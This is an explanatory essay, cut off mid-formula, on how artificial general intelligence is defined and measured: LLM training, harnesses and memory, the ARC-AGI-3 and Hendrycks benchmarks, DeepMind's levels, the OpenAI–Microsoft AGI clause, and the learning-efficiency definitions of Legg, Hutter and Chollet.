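# Artificial general intelligence as a goal: what counts as progress toward it, and how the press reports that progress

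## The goal of general intelligence and how present systems learn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. Several leading AI companies say they are racing to build one, but there is no agreement on what would count. Some researchers judge a system by what it can do, others by how efficiently it learns. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it unmeasurable. Others suspect that companies like it for that reason, since it is easy to claim great progress toward an undefined milestone.

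### From thinking machines to chess computers, and back

The goal of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for a grant to hold a two-month study at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their proposal, which Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* quotes, introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence". It rested on a conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that the goal of human-level intelligence drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years. Some expected to reach it soon. In 1970 Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke", as Scientific American's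 *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports.

Those machines did not arrive, but software built for a single job, such as chess, medical diagnosis or forecasting, did work. IBM notes that each such program showed intelligence only within its own domain. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. By then the field had gone through several booms and busts, and the 1990s were one of the low points that researchers call AI winters. Anyone who still talked about building real thinking machines damaged their reputation. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel says in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that "people thought you were a nutcase".

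The term AGI came out of this frustration, but its first known use was in a 1997 paper about a future arms race, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. By advanced AGI he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to learn and reason with general knowledge, and usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that needed a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared whether they could replace people in running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more neutral than Gubrud's original.

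The term reached the field by another route. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. As Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, tells it, he emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it. But "strong AI", the main alternative, already had a technical meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to programs like Deep Blue. Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper. (The dates are a little uncertain. Goertzel puts the exchange in "2002 or so" and the book in 2005, while Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, give 2001 and 2007.)

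The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, differs from Gubrud's in one respect that matters a great deal for present systems. It requires AGI systems to solve a variety of problems and also to learn to handle new ones that they "didn't know about at the time of their creation".

People in the field disagree about the role of the term "artificial general intelligence" when it was new. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that it was an attempt to return to the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those wasting their time on games, even though some of the work on games later helped the whole field.

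AGI went from the goal of a small community to a corporate aim when companies were founded to pursue it. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, whose researchers call AGI a "critical milestone". OpenAI wrote the goal into its charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The term's meaning has continued to change. According to Musser, many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, an AI system far above human level in nearly all mental tasks. But generality is different from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

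### What training leaves behind

Most current claims about AGI are based on large language models, and an everyday failure shows how these models learn. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant built on such a model for a quarterly sales report on Monday, and it starts the financial year in January. She tells it that her firm's year starts in April, and it redoes the report and gets the quarters right for the rest of the conversation. When she asks for another report in a new session on Tuesday, it starts the year in January again, whereas a new colleague would have needed to be told only once.

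The January habit comes from training. A large language model is a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes such a network as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, pre-training, the network receives a passage of text and produces a probability for each word that might come next. An algorithm compares this output with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Because financial years start in January in most of the text, the weights come to reflect that without anyone entering it as a rule.

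In a second stage, called post-training, developers make this predictor useful by training it further on chosen examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens whatever produced a desirable output and weakens whatever produced a bad one. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the output. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, then release it.

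From that point the weights normally stay fixed, and the model is called frozen. The developer has tested one particular set of weights, and any further change would put the results of those tests in doubt. The same weights also serve every customer, so a correction that is right for one firm would be wrong for another. And training a network on something new can damage what it could do before. Developers do release updates. The Safety Report describes rounds of further fine-tuning after release, and connections to databases of recent facts, both of which avoid repeating the full pre-training. But the rounds of fine-tuning follow the developer's schedule, and a private remark about one firm's accounts will probably never be included in them.

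Monday's correction worked without changing the weights because it was in the context window, the text and other input that a model can use at one time. Besides the user's latest question, the window can hold system instructions, descriptions of tools, outside data and the message history, according to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. With the line about April in the window, the model produced the right quarters. This is in-context learning, which means doing better at a task because of material in the context window, with the weights unchanged. VentureBeat calls it the only part of a large language model that can adapt after training. On Tuesday the window started without that line, so the model, with the same weights, gave the same answer as before the correction.

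Google Research compares the condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and can follow the present moment but forms no lasting new ones. The comparison fits a bare model. A larger context window only postpones the problem. The software engineer Addy Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) fills up on a long job, and that performance starts to decline well before the window is full.

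### What a harness adds

Hardly anyone uses a bare model, though. Between the model and the user sits a harness, the software that feeds the model its input, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines it as the loop that calls the model and routes its requests for tools. In practice the harness sends the model a context, and the model returns text, which may include a request to open a spreadsheet or run a program. The harness does so, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, and the cycle continues until the job is finished. A model in such a loop is an agent. (The Safety Report's word for the surrounding software is "scaffolding".)

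Developers also use the harness to try to make up for the model's lack of memory between sessions. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, write that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that work can continue in the same context window. Another is to keep files outside the window. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that last from one session to the next. The assistant can write "financial year starts in April" to a file on Monday, and on Tuesday the harness puts the file into the context, so the report comes out right.

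The assistant's weights have not changed, although Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* tells developers that their agents can now "learn from every session". The assistant improves only if someone or something writes the right note, finds it again and loads it at the right moment, and Anthropic's engineers concede that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. This is fairly easy for a single fact about April, but it is much less obvious that notes can hold a skill, such as a feel for which of the firm's figures look wrong.

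Harnesses also go out of date. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and added resets to the harness to prevent this. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't have this problem, so the resets were useless. What a system can do therefore depends on both the model and its harness. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues favour testing the two as one system. They accept the awkward result that a model seems to gain intelligence when its harness improves, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

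### Benchmarks and the people behind the human score

Most claims of progress rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. People often cite ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, in arguments about AGI. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. A player who needs fewer actions scores higher.

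The harness has a very large effect here. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness that carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself, and 99.9% with one that also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and compacts long histories. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI switched on the same two features. A headline that gives one of these scores without naming the harness omits much of what produced it.

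A score also needs a baseline for comparison, usually the measured performance of people on the same tasks. The choice of people and the method of measurement matter more than one might expect. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and first used the second-best player as its standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this standard was so strict that a single unlucky choice early in a game could decide a player's score. The baseline is now the median number of actions among those who finished a level, which still leaves out everyone who failed to finish it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. Both claims can be true, and a model that scores 60% looks well below human performance or comfortably above it, depending on which claim a writer cites.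 Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine.

Benchmarks become saturated when top systems score so high that the tests no longer separate them. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. Astra has now saturated the test with the fuller harness, scoring between 96.7% and 99.9% whether reasoning is off or at its highest setting. With the standard harness, the same settings still range from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize said at the launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra did so.

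A high score can mislead in other ways. The Safety Report warns that models have sometimes trained on the test questions, and that their test performance often exceeds their usefulness at work. For example, if a benchmark starts each task in a fresh session, a system like the office assistant loses no marks for repeating the same mistake from one day to the next.

Even with those cautions, the results of late 2026 are remarkable. The release of GPT-6 Astra in September led Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to say that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the model scores 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks at a command line. Within days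 of Huang's remark, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that a stronger internal model produced the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. As recently as February, the Safety Report had listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Astra's scores still vary widely between abilities, and it gets only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Goertzel, who has been using the model, told Musser that everything it does he could do himself, but more slowly.

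## Definitions of AGI by what a system can do

Whether results like Astra's amount to AGI depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several definitions to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On the same evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held if AGI meant good performance at tasks, but failed under a graded scale of capability, a psychological profile and a measure of learning efficiency. It could not be settled under the economic definition, because there was no evidence that the systems could replace labour. These are one researcher's judgments, and the systems have improved since.

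The most influential definitions of AGI are based only on what a system can do. They measure how much paid work it could take over, how it ranks against people across many tasks, or how it scores on each of a set of mental abilities. The Google DeepMind paper that introduced "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that definitions should concern capabilities rather than processes. On this view, a machine does not have to be conscious or think as people do to count as AGI.

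### Paid work, and a contract that depended on it

The charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". One advantage of this definition is that statistics on jobs and wages already exist. But "most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages. A system that beats people at every desk job but cannot lift a box would qualify if desk work makes up more than half of the total, which depends on which of these is counted. Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that OpenAI did not have physical work in mind. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, or whether doing equally good work at a tenth of the price is enough.

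Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value. They further object that a definition based on economic value seems to require that somebody put the system to work. A system might be able to do a pharmacist's job even in a country where the law forbids it to. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, avoid this second problem by asking only whether systems can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

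Forecasters expect a long delay between machines being able to do the work and actually doing it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Both forecasts predate the results of 2026, but the 69-year gap is between answers to the same survey. Differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues find that people with the same definition, employer and data still reach very different conclusions.

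Machines also change what work people are paid to do. Offices once employed clerks to add columns of figures, but that work lost its value when calculators could do it for almost nothing. If the same happens with each task that AI systems master, the remaining valuable work will be whatever they do badly, and the charter's threshold will keep rising.

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). A contract like this needs a condition that someone can check. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

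Profit is a poor guide to general intelligence, although accountants can check it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow product like the iPhone can generate billions. Conversely, a generally intelligent system might earn very little if a competitor gave away an equally good one.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the published terms (OpenAI, 2025), an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end the revenue share, although payments would be spread over a longer period. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains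 from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who can revise it. An outside panel made sense because OpenAI had an interest in an early declaration and Microsoft in a late one.

The panel's verdict no longer seems to matter. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. When OpenAI suggested in September that AGI might have arrived with Astra or be imminent, the claim apparently had no effect on what either company owed the other.

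OpenAI's use of the term has also become looser. The day before the amendment, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeated the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but did not define AGI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing*, took the document as a sign that the company now cares less about AGI than about getting its technology to more people. The charter, which does define AGI, was still on the company's website in June. But OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy and paid work. A system that gives brilliant advice but needs a person to carry it out could be AGI under this definition but not under the charter's.

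### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris and colleagues wanted a scale to measure intermediate progress toward AGI, like the levels of driving automation. They rate performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ranks very high on performance and very low on generality.

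| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | (not rated) |
| 1: Emerging | level with an unskilled person, or slightly above |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans |

From Level 2 up, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for instance, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To count as Competent AGI, a system must perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some.

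The scale helps explain why two people can agree about a system's abilities but disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI (Level 2) corresponds to many earlier definitions of AGI, while the labour replacement in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI (Level 4). One person may have Level 2 in mind and the other Level 4.

Rating an actual system on the scale is harder. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that models such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall. That rating is now out of date, since Astra's results in research-level mathematics mean it doesn't belong with unskilled humans in that subject. But nobody can say exactly where Astra belongs overall, because the scale has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues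 acknowledge that an unambiguous rating would need a standard benchmark. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, still considered the existing benchmarks insufficient.

The word "most" is a problem here too. If ten out of 100 cognitive tasks required a system to learn something and retain it, a frozen model could fail all ten, pass the other ninety and satisfy the percentile rule. Yet Morris and colleagues also describe the ability to learn new skills as a key prerequisite for generality. If they mean this strictly, the model isn't Competent AGI, even though it meets the percentile threshold.

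Others object that the DeepMind scale has only two grades of breadth, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), use five, the fourth of which is success across most human cognitive domains. According to a later survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they grade systems by the number and diversity of tasks the systems master. Unlike the DeepMind scale, theirs can show that a system has become broader without yet being general.

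### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they adapted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by giving people many different tests and working out statistically which abilities vary together. The version Hendrycks and colleagues use has ten broad abilities worth ten points each, so a score of 100% means AGI.

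| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
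| Long-term memory storage | retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The profile is jagged, with very high scores on some abilities and very low scores on others. GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4, with thirteen of those points coming from reasoning and mathematics and ten from sight and hearing. Scores on three abilities did not improve. In retrieval, both models got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

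One of the tests for storage is whether a system applies a user's corrections "consistently and unprompted over time". The office assistant would fail this test because it went back to January on Tuesday, after the user had corrected it about the financial year.

Each ability has a maximum score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, because the tests stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so Astra's success at research-level mathematics can't raise the score. This follows from the definition, which concerns breadth up to a human standard, but it means that the score leaves out some of the most celebrated advances of 2026.

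Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is also unusual in having no fixed set of questions. They specify the tasks, give examples and invite anyone to grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but it also means that two graders can arrive at different totals.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. An article that cites 57% to show how close AI now is to AGI is therefore using a 2025 model's score. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

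### What a zero does to the average

The 57% is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. A geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so GPT-5's zero for storage would make it zero. If GPT-5 had perfect storage and its other scores stayed the same, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 67%, and its geometric mean from 0% to about 61%. With a storage score of 30%, the arithmetic mean would be 60% and the geometric mean about 54%.

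An arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, point for point, while a geometric mean limits this. Full compensation seems wrong for memory, since being good at calculus doesn't make up for an employee forgetting every day what happened the day before. But the geometric mean can be too harsh. In one of the speed tests, the system has to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in twenty seconds, and few people would say a machine lacked general intelligence because it did very badly on tests of that kind.

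Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean, a formula that includes both of these as special cases. For scores s1 to s10 it is

((s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to measuring the area under the curve. A system with similar scores across the ten abilities has a nearly flat curve, so its overall score stays close to its arithmetic mean. GPT-5's curve falls from 58% at p = 1 to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and almost zero below that. Its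 overall score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

Two of these numbers differ from the ones above. The 58% comes from an earlier total for GPT-5. The 16% should strictly be zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth so that the formula still works. The size of the floor matters a lot. With a floor of 1%, which seems low for a memory test, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its overall score about 36% instead of 24%.

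The result also depends on how one divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage and retrieval separately. If they had combined them into one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 on it, and the geometric mean of the resulting nine abilities would be about 54%.

Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about new puzzles, and Fourati notes that 24% is closer to those results than 58% is. This is weak support for the coherence measure, because there is no particular reason to expect percentages on unrelated scales to agree. The measure is more useful as a warning about averages than as a precise measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with no long-term storage could score 90% overall and still suffer from "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

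### Google DeepMind's comparison with people

Burnell and colleagues go further and omit a total. They also divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They treat storage and retrieval as parts of memory, and learning as a separate faculty. They exclude speed from the ten because it depends partly on hardware, but they would still measure it.

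The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and they should be private so that no model has trained on them. A third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Second, a large representative sample of adults does the same tasks. Third, the evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

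Burnell and colleagues improve on Hendrycks and colleagues mainly by comparing systems with a sample of people. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 four points out of ten for vision, but it is hard to tell from that score how many people would do better. A percentile shows this directly. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten as able to match almost anyone in the sample.

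These standards are stricter than they sound. Half of all people are below the median on any given faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the true proportion must be higher, but most people would surely fall below the median on at least one. A machine that met these standards would have more even abilities than a typical human.

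So far the framework is a plan. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and it says that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition in particular. The framework therefore can't yet settle an argument about Astra or any other model.

### Four cases

The main definitions of AGI all correctly exclude a pocket calculator. It outperforms everyone at arithmetic, but it does almost no economically valuable work on its own. Morris and colleagues place calculator software at Level 0, meaning it isn't AI. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, a calculator could earn at most three points, two for arithmetic and one for speed with numbers, and probably fewer, since it can't read a word problem. The only test it could in principle pass is the old $100 billion one, if enough people bought calculators.

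The chatbots of 2023 are a less clear case. They fell far short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, and GPT-4 scored 27%. Yet Morris and colleagues called them Emerging AGI, in the same row of their table as SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that could converse only about a world of toy blocks. Systems in that row perform at roughly the level of an unskilled human. SHRDLU and the chatbots are in different columns because SHRDLU was narrow and the chatbots were general. A headline that dropped the word "Emerging" would make this cautious rating read like an announcement of AGI.

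A human specialist fails most of these tests, and a system that doesn't qualify as AGI may have failed one that no human could pass. No one outperforms other people at most economically valuable work. A heart surgeon may be in the 99th percentile of surgeons, but she isn't Competent in the sense of Morris and colleagues, because she would also have to compete at translation, bookkeeping and programming with people who do those things well. She would do better with Hendrycks and colleagues, who test only what an educated adult might be expected to know and do. But they describe 100% as mastery of everything tested, which goes beyond having a college degree.

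This isn't necessarily a fault. OpenAI's charter is about a change in the economy that no individual could bring about but thousands of copies of one model might. But it does make "human-level" a misleading summary of the charter and of the higher DeepMind levels.

The last case is a company's models taken together. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a collection of specialised models, each better than people at one kind of job, might satisfy it even if none was general. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its harness and any other AI systems it can call on. If one product passes each request to the right model, the collection counts as a single system. If the models are separate products, combining their best scores produces a profile of a system that nobody can use.

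Adding specialist models doesn't repair every weakness, either. If a company attached perfect vision and hearing models to GPT-5, the arithmetic total would rise from 57% to 67%, the same gain as from perfect memory. But if the new models also stored nothing, the geometric mean would still be zero, and the office worker would still have to explain her financial year every morning.

### Whether AGI arrived with the first chatbots

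In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that AGI already existed. They considered generality its essential property and thought the language models of the time had it. The models could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Agüera y Arcas restated the case to Musser in September 2026. A chess engine and a language model each learn one task, but predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world. He suggests that a machine that has mastered language gains a much broader capacity. He accepts that language and reasoning are separate in humans, since people with brain damage can lose their language and still do mathematics or compose music, but he says language models have no such clean separation.

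Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but also require a standard of performance. Their example of a model that falls short is one that writes code and does mathematics but isn't reliably correct. This was a good reply in 2023 but is weaker now, because code and mathematics are where models have improved most. Anyone who still denies that they are AGI needs to point to a different shortcoming. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, for example, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet to learn. A higher score on any of the tests above would presumably not satisfy Bach, because he objects to how the models got their abilities, not to what they can do.

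Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's position has some merit. The step from programs with one function to programs that respond to any request was large, and the percentages tend to hide it. But GPT-4 had already met their definition by 2023, so the definition can't be used to measure progress since then, and nothing Astra does can count as the arrival of AGI under it.

### Whether humans are general

All these definitions use people as the standard of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think this is a mistake. (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is one of the four authors.) They argue that evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and that we overlook the rest because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player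 of all time. Any decent chess program can beat him, so he is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, who are bad at it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. They say the brain is general in that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

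Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here. Any programmable computer can in principle carry out any computation given enough time and memory, and nobody would call a laptop generally intelligent for that reason. But their argument does more damage to the word "general" than to the definitions. A test of whether a machine has the breadth of an educated adult is still meaningful, even if adults turn out to be rather narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that the wording of a field's goal matters, because researchers who take humans to be general will aim merely to imitate them.

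Their case against particular definitions is less careful. They call the definition of Morris and colleagues infeasible because no system with finite resources could perform well on such a wide range of tasks. To support their general case, they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every possible problem. But Morris and colleagues require good performance only on most human cognitive tasks, which are a very small part of all possible problems. The table of failed definitions also lists the charter's wording twice, with a different fault each time. One entry credits the wording to Morris and colleagues, who only quoted it as a case study.

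As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also take on useful tasks that humans can't do. They don't say who decides what is important, so the proposal has much the same gap as "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter. They would measure how quickly a system learns a new task rather than test its performance, which would need an ever-growing list of tasks.

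## Definitions of AGI by how efficiently a system learns

Psychologists disagreed about whether to measure ability or learning long before anyone proposed to build AGI. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote Woodrow and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child can do much less but often adapts faster. A test of present ability, such as the ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues, would rank the adult higher and would underrate a quick learner who had little schooling. Among machines, such a test tends to overrate slow learners, because a developer can give them an enormous amount of training.

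### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent can be a program, an animal or a person. On each turn it receives an observation and a reward from its environment and then chooses an action. Almost any game or problem can take this form. The agent's universal intelligence is

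Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a next action.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
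- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

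Under this definition Deep Blue has almost no intelligence. It collects a lot of reward in one fairly complicated environment, chess, and next to none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. The definition also favours fast learners. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1/2^k in round k if its action differs from its previous one. An agent that repeats the same action for the first ten rounds misses more than 99% of the available reward.

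Nobody can calculate the number, though. To find K for an environment, you have to show that no shorter program produces it. Running all the shorter programs doesn't work, because some never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which. Nobody can build AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, either. Legg and Hutter accept this, and point out that mathematicians define a random sequence exactly even though any practical test checks for only some of the patterns that would disqualify it.

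The weights are a more serious problem. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. A hospital ward takes far more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, so being able to run one would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score much higher than some learning algorithms, which makes the formula an awkward standard for "human-level". The formula also ignores how an agent got its ability, so a developer could raise the score considerably by programming in answers to the simple environments, which have most of the weight.

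### Skill relative to practice and prior knowledge

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, wanted a definition that would rule this out. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, developers can "buy" any level of skill at a task without making a system better at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Each task contributes

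skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

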